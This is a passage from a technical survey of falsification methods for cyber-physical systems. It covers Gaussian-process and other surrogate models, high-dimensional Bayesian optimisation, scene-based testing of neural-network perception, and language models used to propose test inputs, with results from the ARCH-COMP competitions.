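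The reason CRLFal did so well is less clear. By the definition of Zhang, An and colleagues, the causation distance for CC4 stays at its maximum for the first 30 seconds, since a five-second stretch with a large enough gap could still begin. If CRLFal uses this distance unchanged, the agent gets no useful reward for its first six input segments and has to learn their value from what happens later. It also has very little data, since 44 runs at one action per segment provide 880 steps, while the network that chooses the inputs has more than 40,000 parameters. Its success may therefore come partly from the kinds of inputs that a barely trained network produces, such as long stretches at extreme values. Running the same network without training would test this.

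### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Results like ForeSee's on CC2 and CC4 can look like evidence for the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is more specific than its common summary, "no search method is best for every problem". It covers all functions that assign a score from a finite set Y to each test in a finite set X. A search method is any rule that uses the scores so far to pick a test it has not yet tried. For any sequence of m scores, every method observes exactly that sequence on the same number of functions, which is |Y|^(|X|−m) for methods without randomness.

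If there are three tests, each either safe or violating, there are eight possible functions from tests to outcomes. Whichever test a method tries first, it finds a violation for four of them. After two different tests, it has found a violation for six, however it chose the second. Guided search is therefore no better than random sampling when averaged over all functions with equal weight.

A benchmark is one of these functions, and the theorem allows one method to be far better than another on any single function. Benchmark results therefore can't prove or refute the theorem, whether a tool fails on one benchmark or beats all others on every published one. The theorem follows from counting functions, so it doesn't need experimental support.

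It also has limited relevance to real systems, because the average gives equal weight to every function. In most of those functions, the score of one test doesn't help predict the scores of similar tests. In a car, slightly more throttle usually changes the speed only slightly, and hill climbing takes advantage of this on AT1. CRLFal also needed fewer simulations than random sampling on CC2 and CC4. On AT53, which requires the car to stay in third gear after shifting into it, random sampling was faster, with 1.5 simulations on average against 13. The 2026 competition had no clear winner, but it covered only eight tools and a few dozen requirements, and a better tool could change that.

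## Learning a cheap model of the system

Some industrial models take hours to simulate once, so even a few hundred simulations can be too many. Surrogate methods put extra computation into choosing each test so that they need fewer of them. They all follow the same loop:

1. Simulate a few tests, often chosen at random.
2. Fit a cheap approximation, the surrogate model, to the results.
3. Search the surrogate for the most promising test.
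4. Run that test on the real simulator.
5. Stop if it violates the requirement. Otherwise, add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and search again.

Step 4 catches any violation that exists only in the surrogate.

Some surrogates predict the robustness score directly from the test. This means predicting only one number, but the tester needs a new surrogate for every requirement. Other surrogates predict how the system's outputs change over time. This is harder, but the same surrogate works for any requirement on those outputs.

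### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation usually models the score with a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested input. The model treats the scores of any set of tests as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the tests get further apart. A common choice for the correlation between tests x and x′ is

e^(−r²/2), where r² = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ².

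The length scale ℓᵢ is roughly how far coordinate i has to move before the score changes much. This formula assumes the score is very smooth, with no jumps.

Let c and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation that the model assumes before any simulation. Let y be the list of scores so far, K the table of correlations between the simulated tests, and k(x) the correlations between those tests and a new test x. For a simulator without randomness, the predicted mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) are

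m(x) = c + k(x) K⁻¹ (y − c)

s(x)² = s₀² × (1 − k(x) K⁻¹ k(x)ᵀ).

Close to a simulated test, the mean approaches the observed score and the uncertainty approaches zero. Far from every simulated test, the mean returns to c and the uncertainty to s₀, the values they would have without any data.

An acquisition rule uses these two numbers to pick the next test. Silvetti and colleagues use the predicted probability of a violation,

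P(score below 0) = Φ(−m(x)/s(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a test is a single number between 0 and 1, the length scale is 0.2, c is 20 and s₀ is 10. The first two simulations scored 25 at x = 0.2 and 5 at x = 0.6. The formulas then give these values for three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of a violation |
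|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 10.6% |
| 1.00 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 3.6% |

The candidate at 0.65 has the lowest predicted score, but it is so close to a known test that a violation there is unlikely. The one at 1.00 is almost unexplored, but its predicted score is near the average of 20. The best choice is 0.75, because its predicted score is fairly low and very uncertain. Silvetti and colleagues draw a candidate at random in proportion to these probabilities, so they occasionally test the others.

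Another common rule, expected improvement, picks the test that would beat the best score so far by the largest amount on average. It would also pick 0.75 here.

This extra computation saves time only if simulations are slow. On one transmission requirement, the prototype built by Silvetti and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 simulations, compared with 43.1 for the earlier method, but it took 9.1 seconds in total, compared with 4.9.

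### Why the model weakens in many dimensions

The average distance between random tests grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, and the correlation falls exponentially with the square of the distance. The table shows the effect when every coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 with a length scale of 0.5.

| Search space | Dimension | Typical distance between two tests | Correlation at that distance |
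|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Transmission, smooth inputs | 10 | 1.29 | 0.036 |
| Steam condenser, prescribed inputs | 20 | 1.83 | 0.0013 |
| Line of cars, prescribed inputs | 40 | 2.58 | 0.0000016 |

Distances between tests also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Their standard deviation is more than a third of the average distance in three dimensions and less than a tenth in forty, which leaves few tests close enough to a new one to help predict its score. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) found that with a length scale of 0.5 in 24 dimensions, even 5,000 evenly spread tests were practically independent under the model.

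Researchers disagree about where the search goes when the model is this uncertain. *BOCK* (Oh, Gavves and Welling, 2018) describes a drift towards the boundary. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional space is near its edge. In a cube, the share of the volume within 5% of the side length from a face is 27% in three dimensions and 98.5% in forty. These regions are also far from the data, so the model is most uncertain there, and acquisition rules that favour uncertain points keep choosing them.

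Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement does nearly the opposite when the simulated tests are independent under the model. If the best score so far is better than the assumed mean by z standard deviations, the correlation q between the next test and the best one satisfies

q × √((1 + q)/(1 − q)) ≥ z.

For z = 1, q is at least 0.54. With a length scale of 0.5, the next test is then within about 0.55 of the best one, even in forty dimensions. Random tests there are typically 2.6 apart, so the method has become a local search. Hvarfner and colleagues accept that the boundary drift can still occur when the fitted length scales are very long in some coordinates, so both accounts can be right in different circumstances.

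A drift to the boundary may even help falsification, since the known counterexample to the 120 mph limit (AT1) is at a corner of the search space. Oh and colleagues counter the drift by stretching the centre of the space and compressing the edges, because they expect the best solution near the centre. That would probably make the AT1 violation harder to find. In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) gave one of the methods they tested the opposite prior belief, that violations lie near the edges.

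### Four remedies and a dispute

Some methods assume a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few coordinates, or combinations of them, affect the score much. REMBO, for example, picks a few random directions and searches only among combinations of those. This works well if the assumption holds, but a violation that depends on many separate inputs may lie outside the space it searches.

Additive models assume that the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few coordinates. A 40-dimensional problem might become 20 two-dimensional ones, which are much easier to learn. Robustness fits this assumption poorly, because for "and" and "always" it is the lowest margin rather than the sum of the margins.

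A third remedy is to model and search only a box, called a trust region, around the best test so far. TuRBO doubles the box's sides after a run of improvements and halves them after a run of failures. In the version Shahrooei and colleagues used, the sides start at 0.75 of the full range, and the search restarts with a new box once they fall below about 0.008. As with BEACON's box, shrinking the box quickly excludes most of the space when there are many dimensions, so TuRBO relies on restarts to explore other areas.

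The last remedy keeps the whole space but uses longer length scales. If they grow with the square root of the dimension, starting from 0.5 in three dimensions, the correlation between typical tests stays at 0.37 in any number of dimensions. Hvarfner and colleagues build this growth into the prior belief about length scales, which amounts to assuming that each coordinate matters less when there are more of them. The data can still shorten the scale of any coordinate that turns out to matter a lot.

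With this change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation came first or second on most of the high-dimensional tasks that Hvarfner and colleagues tested, and it was clearly the best on a robot-control task with 6,392 dimensions. They conclude that the problem was the complexity that the usual settings assume, not the dimension itself. They still expect a specialised method to do better when its assumptions hold. For instance, a method that looks for a few important coordinates did best on test functions that had only four or six of them.

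*Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with an even smaller change. Software usually fits the length scales step by step from a starting value of about 0.69. Starting from the square root of the dimension instead greatly improved performance on all the paper's benchmarks.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, explain why the starting value of the length scales matters so much. When the length scales start short and there are many dimensions, the slope that guides the fitting is practically zero. Even 500 steps would change a length scale by less than 0.0001, so the model never learns from the data. Starting with long length scales avoids this, and Papenmeier and colleagues get state-of-the-art results without any prior belief about them.

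The acquisition rule has a similar problem. It is almost flat far from the data, so the program that maximises it hardly moves from its random starting points and the search becomes nearly random. Successful methods also start the maximisation from slightly altered copies of the best tests. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the good results on problems with around 1,000 dimensions to this local search rather than to an accurate model.

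The 2024 results therefore show that plain Bayesian optimisation can perform well in many dimensions, but they don't show that its model describes the whole space well. Hvarfner and colleagues also start half of their candidates near the best test, so the method could have performed well without such a model.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to falsification. Hvarfner and colleagues used tasks such as tuning machine-learning models and controlling simulated robots, whereas robustness scores can have plateaus and jumps. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process needs short length scales to fit a function that varies quickly, but then can't model it globally in many dimensions. With longer length scales, the model would smooth over a jump caused by a gear change.

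### Separate models for the parts of a requirement

When a requirement joins several parts with "and", its robustness is the lowest of the parts' values, so it has a kink wherever a different part becomes the lowest. A single Gaussian process fits these kinks badly. Silvetti and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each part and combine the predicted probabilities. In a toy problem with one smooth part and one that falls below zero only in narrow regions, this reduced the average number of tests from 55 to 17.

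Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation extends the idea to sets of requirements. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe a version called ConBO-LS in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. It joins all the requirements for a system with "and", concentrates on the most promising ones, and drops each requirement once it finds a violation of it. It begins with 100 sampled tests and shares one budget across all the requirements.

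CCx suits this method because it consists of four similar requirements, one for each gap between neighbouring cars. Each gap must stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. These are the 2025 results, with the mean number of simulations in successful runs in brackets:

| Inputs | Random sampling | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|
| free choice | 7 of 10 (338.1) | 10 of 10 (232.2) |
| prescribed steps | 6 of 10 (396.7) | 10 of 10 (244.2) |

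If failed runs used their full budgets, ConBO-LS was four to six times as efficient as random sampling, even though its budget also covered five other requirements. ATheNA needed only 146 simulations in each format, but its team had written a score for this requirement by hand.

On AT1, a requirement with only one part, ConBO-LS found no violation in any of its ten runs with smooth inputs. Part-X, whose regional models are Gaussian processes, found one in each of its ten runs. This is consistent with local models working better, but Part-X also had a full budget for AT1 alone, while ConBO-LS split one budget among ten requirements.

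### Mixing crude and accurate simulators

An engineer may already have a cheap approximation in the form of a simpler simulator. Multi-fidelity methods learn from both versions. Shahrooei and colleagues assume that the scores are related by

accurate score(x) = η × crude score(x) + gap(x),

where η is a constant and the gap has its own Gaussian process. For each possible test on each simulator, the method estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest score lies, then divides by the cost. In a task where a controller balances a pole on a cart, an accurate run counts as 20.8 times as expensive as a crude one. A crude run is then the better choice unless the accurate one would be more than 20.8 times as informative.

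The experiments covered five controllers trained by reinforcement learning, two on simple control tasks and three on driving. The method needed between 3% and 70% less computation per confirmed counterexample than Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator alone. Some violations found on the crude simulators did not occur on the accurate one, so the method still has to check its findings there.

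These savings are hard to translate into computing time because Shahrooei and colleagues define relative cost as the ratio of running times multiplied by how similar the two simulators' outputs are. Some of the crude simulators also change the situation being simulated, not just the precision of the calculation. The crude cart simulator, for example, pushes the cart with half the force. Shahrooei and colleagues themselves question the assumption of a linear relationship, since robustness is not a continuous function, and they suspect the model becomes less accurate as the dimension grows. In the nine-dimensional highway task, TuRBO on the accurate simulator alone had a lower cost per counterexample than their method with three simulators.

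### Decision trees

In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) replace the smooth surface with a decision tree. Their tool, FlexiFal, trains the tree on random simulations to predict robustness. Each branch tests one coordinate, such as whether the first throttle value is above 80. Each endpoint, or leaf, predicts the average robustness of the training runs that reach it.

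The method picks a leaf with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. The answers on the path to that leaf define a box in the search space. FlexiFal simulates random tests inside the box and retrains the tree if none of them violates the requirement.

A tree doesn't assume smoothness, since its prediction is constant within each box and can jump at the edges. But it can't extrapolate, because each leaf predicts the average of its scores. That average can be negative only if at least one score is, so a leaf that predicts a violation must already contain one. Before the first counterexample, the tree can only direct the search to the boxes with the lowest scores so far. It is therefore better at finding more violations of a known kind than at finding the first. On the F-16, FlexiFal found its first counterexample with 400 simulations and 50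 counterexamples with 500.

The tree-based method found violations of 33 of the 37 requirements that Kundu and colleagues tested. The four it missed included AT1 and also CC4, the requirement on the last two cars that random sampling never violated. They acknowledge that the method generally needs more simulations than other tools. They also chose the number of initial simulations for each requirement by trial and error, and the published counts don't appear to include those trials.

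FlexiFal can instead use a neural network as the surrogate and search it with methods designed to fool image classifiers and similar networks. This version did find a violation of AT1, but in only one run out of ten, and training the network took four hours.

### Linear models of the system itself

ARIsTEO, a tool built for models that take hours to run, predicts the system's outputs instead of its robustness. For a system with one input u and one output y, the surrogate in its competition entry has the form

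y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + b₁ u(t−d) + b₂ u(t−d−1),

where d is a fixed delay. Time-series analysts call this an ARX model. It has only four coefficients to learn, and a 50-second run sampled every hundredth of a second provides about 5,000 time steps, so ARIsTEO can fit its first surrogate to a single simulation. It then runs an ordinary falsification search on the surrogate.

Linearity is a much stronger assumption than smoothness. In a linear model that starts at rest, doubling the input doubles the output at every moment, which isn't true of a car that changes gear.

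FReaK also uses a linear model, but in transformed coordinates. Take a system with two variables that follow these rules at each step:

x → 0.9x

y → 0.5y + x²

The second rule is non-linear because of the square. But if z = x² becomes a third variable, the rules are

x → 0.9x, y → 0.5y + z, z → 0.81z,

which are all linear. This is a Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Most real systems have no finite set of extra variables that makes the rules exactly linear, so FReaK uses up to 20 randomly generated functions and fits the best linear rules to the simulations. The result is an approximation that can bend where ARIsTEO's can't, although it still has to smooth over sudden switches.

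Because the rules are linear, FReaK can compute the set of all states the surrogate can reach under the allowed inputs. It then writes the requirement as a system of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables that track which part of the requirement determines the robustness. A standard solver finds the run with the lowest robustness in that set, and FReaK tries that run's input on the real simulator.

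The 2025 competition shows how differently these surrogates perform. The results are for inputs whose shape the participants could choose:

| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | ConBO-LS | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) |
| AT2 (engine-speed limit) | 10 of 10 (7.6) | 10 of 10 (29.0) | 10 of 10 (9.7) | 10 of 10 (2.1) |
| AT54 (staying in fourth gear) | 3 of 10 (932) | 8 of 10 (577.2) | 6 of 10 (1,008.3) | 10 of 10 (2.4) |
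| AT6a (speed limit at low engine speed) | 10 of 10 (74.4) | 5 of 10 (24.4) | 10 of 10 (187.4) | 10 of 10 (7.4) |
| CC2 (gap must reach 15) | 10 of 10 (15.4) | 10 of 10 (8.0) | 10 of 10 (20.2) | 10 of 10 (3.0) |
| CC4 (gap must stay at 8 or more for a while) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (176.7) |

FReaK found violations of all ten transmission requirements in every run, using fewer than nine simulations on average for each. ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS, which also use surrogate models, sometimes did worse than random sampling, so a surrogate doesn't always improve the search.

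Much of the difference probably comes from how FReaK searches its surrogate. In a linear model, the speed at any moment is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is highest when each input is at one end of its range. If the surrogate predicts that throttle raises the speed and braking lowers it, an exact solver will choose full throttle and no brake. ARIsTEO's surrogate is also linear, but its sampling-based search may not get close enough to that combination. The CC4 results support this explanation. Kundu and colleagues classify its line of cars as a system with linear dynamics, so a linear surrogate should suit it well, yet ARIsTEO never found a violation. However, the two tools also fit different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the solver.

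FReaK did less well on some requirements with prescribed step inputs. CC4 took 1,349.9 simulations on average. On CCx, FReaK succeeded in only seven of ten runs, and those averaged 1,723.6 simulations, so at least one must have exceeded the competition's limit of 1,500. Coarse time steps may be part of the reason. The surrogate normally takes one step per control point, and Khandait and colleagues give the example of 10-second steps in a 100-second run. Steps that long would miss most of what happens within the five-second periods in CC4. On the Toyota engine benchmark, FReaK's steps had to be shortened from five seconds to one.

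The 2025 results also leave out how long the tools took to compute each test. FReaK tunes its surrogate, computes the reachable states and solves an optimisation problem for every new test, which could take far longer than simulating the transmission. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its 2025 results can't be compared directly with those of the newer tools.

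## Using knowledge of the system to shrink the search

An engineer already knows that throttle makes a car go faster, while a surrogate model has to learn this from simulations. The engineer can use such knowledge to exclude most of the search space. This can make the search much shorter, but it will miss any violation in the excluded part.

### Which directions matter

The effective dimension of a score is the number of directions in the search space that affect it. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, the 2013 paper that introduced REMBO, defines it formally. In essence, a function f has effective dimension d if d is the size of the smallest subspace for which

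f(x + v) = f(x) for every x and every v at right angles to the subspace.

For example, a score that depends only on the average of 20 inputs has an effective dimension of 1. With smooth inputs, AT1 (the 120 mph limit) has ten dimensions but an effective dimension of at most eight, because the last two throttle values come too late to affect the score.

This definition counts a direction even if it changes the score by only a thousandth. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) therefore uses an approximate version, the ε-effective dimension, which ignores directions that change the score by no more than a small amount ε. In falsification, however, even a small change can decide the result. Starting from full throttle and no brake, closing the throttle at the last four control points lowers the car's peak speed in the first 20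 seconds from 120.2 to 119.6 mph. With ε = 1, this 0.6 mph change would be small enough to ignore, yet it determines whether the run violates AT1.

*Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) proves that if REMBO searches along at least as many random directions as the effective dimension, the space it searches almost certainly includes a test with the best possible score. When the inputs have limits, the guarantee holds only with some fixed probability. For AT1, the theorem would require eight directions, which would barely shrink the search. Two random directions would be much easier to search but would probably miss the known counterexample, which needs six values at the right extremes, one of 64 possible combinations. The plane spanned by two random directions reaches at most 12 of these combinations, so its chance of including the right one is at most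 19%.

An engineer can choose a better plane by holding each pedal constant for the whole run. Each test is then a pair of numbers, or a point in a square, and full throttle with no brake is one corner. This works because a small, easily described family of tests happens to include a counterexample. The effective dimension stays the same, since the score still depends on up to eight numbers. Suppose again that the throttle has to be in the top tenth of its range and the brake in the bottom tenth. A random pair of constants then violates AT1 once in 100 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 when five values have to be right separately.

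Many published problems have answers this simple. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) describes an algorithm that immediately finds violations at extreme inputs, and attributes its good results to the considerable share of possible inputs that violate the requirement in many falsification problems. AT1 with freely varying inputs also has violations at extreme inputs, but only a small share of its possible inputs violate the requirement.

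### Scenes instead of pixels

For a controller that steers by camera, the choice of search space matters even more. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has about 4.3 million digits. Almost all of these pictures look like static and would never come from a camera on a road.

A tester also can't choose the camera images in advance, because what the camera sees at second 10 depends on how the car has steered until then. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, therefore argue that the input to a test should be a description of the scene. The simulator places the objects, runs the car and generates the sensor readings as the car moves. In their experiment, a car takes one 100-by-50-pixel laser scan per second. A run on the longest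 track produces about 90 scans, or 450,000 pixel values, but the scene differs from test to test only in the positions of three obstacles, which can be described with six numbers.

### Separating the camera from the brakes

Even with a good scene description, most mistakes by an image-recognition network are harmless. If a car is far from an obstacle and moving slowly, it can miss the obstacle in one picture and still stop in time. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use this to narrow the search. Their method analyses the network and the rest of the system separately and then combines the results:

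1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting conditions that lead to a violation anyway.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the violations again.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. This is the region of uncertainty, where the network's answers can decide the outcome.
4. Generate pictures that match those conditions and find the ones the real network gets wrong.
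5. Simulate the complete system with those pictures.

The first two steps involve no pictures. In the main experiment, an emergency braking system must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The only starting conditions are the car's speed (up to 40 mph) and its distance from the vehicle (up to 60 metres). Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres, so the camera matters only beyond that.

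For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues described each picture with three numbers: the other vehicle's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness. They generated 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three dimensions and tested AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on them. AlexNet tended to recognise vehicles in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road. The distance in the picture has to match the distance in the simulation, so the combined problem has only four dimensions.

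The robustness of the requirement is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, so a negative value means a collision. These are some of the results with dark pictures:

| Starting speed and distance | Position of the other vehicle | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle of the road | −24.38 |
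| 31 mph, 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

Moving the other vehicle sideways prevented the collision, which confirms that the network's mistake was the cause. Three other suspected counterexamples turned out to be harmless, with 7 to 10 metres to spare. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a vehicle in one picture, although it classified the neighbouring pictures correctly. A test of the network alone would have counted this as a failure, but it made no difference to the system, which relies on radar when a vehicle is less than five metres away, as this one was.

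The method depends on the always-wrong network being the worst case. That is plausible for emergency braking, where nothing is worse than never seeing the obstacle, but it may not hold for a controller that steers. A network that is right for two seconds and then wrong could steer a car into a barrier that the car would have avoided with an always-wrong network. Some dangerous conditions would then lie outside the region of uncertainty.

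In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues skipped the two imaginary networks and searched the picture space directly. They trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road, and it was right on about 95% of the pictures it hadn't been trained on. They then varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified pictures. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

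### Changing a scene a little at a time

Elimelech and colleagues keep the complete system together and save effort in another way. Their method, meta-planning, builds a tree of simulated scenes. Each entry stores the positions of the obstacles, the path the car took and everything its sensor recorded. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an earlier scene. In 80% of cases this is the one in which the car came closest to a collision. Otherwise, the method draws a random scene and picks the most similar one in the tree.
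2. Shift a random selection of the obstacles by a random amount.
3. Find the first moment at which the car's sensor would have recorded something different.
4. Resume the simulation from that moment and add the result to the tree.

If the car's sensor first detects a moved obstacle at second 60 of a 90-second run, the simulator needs to rerun only the last 30 seconds. This works only for local changes, because fog or a different track would affect the sensor from the beginning and require a full rerun.

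The test system was a car on a winding track, controlled by a neural network that had learned by trial and error to reach the end without a collision. The aim was to find positions for three small round obstacles that would make the car crash. The table shows the average number of scenes tested over 20 attempts, with the total number of simulated control steps in brackets.

| Method | Shortest track | Longest track |
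|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 84 (3,009) | 240 (21,726) |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 (3,457) | 211 (19,357) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 156 (14,411) |
| Meta-planning, scenes chosen at random | 112 (3,354) | 197 (12,673) |
| Meta-planning, as described above | 57 (1,766) | 110 (7,518) |

A scene has six dimensions on both tracks, but crashes are harder to find on the longer track. The obstacles have more room there, which reduces the share of scenes that cause a crash from about 1 in 84 to 1 in 240. Even 1 in 240 is large compared with AT1. Searching over scenes instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values lets random sampling find a crash in a few hundred tests.

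On the longest track, meta-planning needed about half as many control steps as Bayesian optimisation. The reduction came about equally from testing fewer scenes and from simulating less of each one. With only 20 attempts, each average could easily be off by 20%, so the difference in the number of scenes is only suggestive. On the shortest track, the two methods performed almost equally well. Bayesian optimisation ran with the default settings of a standard software package, and the genetic algorithm simulated every scene from the start, although it could have reused earlier runs when its changes were local enough. Elimelech and colleagues recommend meta-planning as one more option and don't claim that it will always perform best.

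### Failures outside the description

A search can find only failures that occur in scenarios its variables can describe. The track always had three obstacles of the same radius, and the car always started from the same point. If the network fails only with a wide obstacle, or with four obstacles close together, searching over those six numbers will never reveal the failure. In the braking experiment, the pictures all showed the same desert road, so the search could not have found a failure caused by rain or a low sun.

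The tester can add such features, but each one adds dimensions, and someone has to think of it first. This is hardest with neural networks, because a person would not always notice the features that cause errors. Dreossi and colleagues wrote the link between their three numbers and the pictures by hand. They suggest future tools could derive the description from the training data, or measure which changes most affect the network's output.

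Leaving out pixel-level changes is usually sensible, but it can miss real failures. A scratch on the lens or a sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels, and a description of road positions and brightness doesn't include such changes. Pixel-level search can find these failures, along with many that would never happen on a road.

### Asking a language model for the next test

An engineer has to turn knowledge into a hand-written score, as ATheNA's team does, or into a smaller search space. A large language model can use some of the same knowledge directly, because it has read a great deal about cars and pedals. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, asks a language model to propose each test. The request includes:

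- the requirement, written in signal temporal logic
- the name, time and permitted range of each control point
- the last ten tests and their robustness scores
- the system's outputs in those tests, including their values at the critical time, which is the moment that determined the score.

For AT1, the critical time is when the car reaches its highest speed within the first 20 seconds. The language model returns ten numbers, the simulator runs them, and the result is added to the next request. The search does not begin with random tests, so the language model chooses even the first one.

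Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran it on 21 requirements with smooth inputs, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and compared it with the tools in the 2025 competition. It ranked first on 12 requirements and tied for first on two more. On six requirements, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs. Three of those six were easy, since random sampling needed only 8 to 15 simulations on average. Random sampling had failed in every run of 1,500 simulations on the other three: AT1, the F-16 crash and NNx, a requirement on how the levitating magnet settles during the first three seconds.

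The tests were repeated with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, which was given different amounts of information to find out which information helped. In the first version, it received only numbered inputs and scores. The table gives the successful runs, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. Random sampling had up to 1,500 simulations per run, and the language model had 100.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Numbers only | With names and the requirement | With outputs and critical time as well |
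|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 (25.2) | 10 of 10 (1.4) | 10 of 10 (1.2) |
| F-16 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (3.3) | 10 of 10 (4.1) | 10 of 10 (3.2) |
| NNx | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| AT6a (speed limit at low engine speed) | 10 of 10 (74.4) | 7 of 10 (42.6) | 9 of 10 (33.9) | 10 of 10 (9.7) |
| CC5 (a condition on two gaps between cars) | 10 of 10 (28.5) | 10 of 10 (12.0) | 5 of 10 (59.0) | 7 of 10 (29.0) |

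The names and the requirement accounted for nearly all of the improvement on AT1 but only a little of it on AT6a, where most came from seeing how the car had behaved in earlier tests. AT6a requires a compromise between high speed and low engine speed, so knowing what the pedals do isn't enough to find the right amount of throttle.

On the F-16 and NNx, the model did just as well when it was not told what the numbers meant, so its results there need another explanation. It may have succeeded by choosing simple inputs, such as every value at its maximum or every value in the middle of its range, which uniform sampling almost never produces. The F-16's three starting angles have only eight combinations of extremes. If just one combination causes a crash, trying them in random order takes 4.5 simulations on average, which is close to what the model needed. Ernst and Fejlek's random sampling,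 which favours simple, extreme inputs, also did well on many requirements without a language model.

CC5 shows that extra information can make the search worse. Its formula contains four nested time windows, and the small model may have derived the wrong plan from it. The larger gpt-5-mini, given all the information, succeeded in every run, taking 17.1 simulations on average.

### Where the language models struggled

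With gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of AT51 or AT54, the requirements on staying in first and fourth gear. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model, it found a violation of AT54, but in only one run out of ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to plateaus in the robustness score. LLM-Falsifier found no violation on the steam condenser with any of the three models.

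The tool's most revealing failure was on NN, the main requirement for the magnet's neural-network controller. It succeeded in one of ten runs with gpt-5-mini, after 97 simulations, and never with the other two models. Random sampling succeeded every time, after 38.6 simulations on average. At that rate it would succeed within 100 simulations about 93% of the time, so the low limit doesn't explain the tool's failure. The input is a series of target heights for the magnet, and neither its name nor everyday experience helps predict which series will make the controller violate the requirement. A tendency to choose tidy inputs may even have kept the search away from the violations.

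LLM-Falsifier also never found a violation of NNβ, which is harder to violate because it allows the magnet a wider tolerance. But GLLMPro, a second tool based on a language model, found one in all ten of its runs in the 2026 competition, after 170.1 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues report that GLLMPro uses the larger gpt-5 model, which proposes up to eight tests at a time. The tool discards duplicates and illegal inputs before simulating the rest.

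The two results don't contradict each other, because GLLMPro's median was 160 simulations, so at least half of its runs would have failed under LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100. GLLMPro also used the prescribed step-shaped inputs, which for this system consist of three constant segments. These inputs make the problem easier: random sampling found violations of NNβ in four of ten runs with steps and in none with smooth inputs. Still, if each failed run used its full budget, random sampling needed about 2,600 simulations per counterexample, around 15 times as many as GLLMPro. An obvious first guess can't explain a success that takes 170 simulations, so the model must have made some use of the earlier scores.

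GLLMPro's other results were uneven. It violated AT1 with its first simulation in every run. On AT54 it needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 47.9 for random sampling. On CC5 it succeeded in seven of ten runs, while random sampling succeeded in all ten.

Each proposal also takes time. On the transmission, one round of LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini and 11 seconds with gpt-5-nano. That is too slow to be worthwhile when the system model simulates quickly, but it hardly matters for an industrial model that takes hours per run. All the language models tested date from 2025, and the larger ones generally did better. On CCx, which concerns the minimum gap between neighbouring cars, gpt-5-mini succeeded in every run, after 9 simulations on average, while gpt-5-nano succeeded in one run out of ten. Newer models may therefore overcome some of these failures.

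### Reasoning or recall

The successes are harder to interpret because the benchmarks are public and some of the answers could have been in a language model's training data. The transmission model has been a standard test since 2015, and the competition reports include every requirement. Since 2021, participants have submitted their counterexamples for checking, and the organisers keep the results in an open repository.

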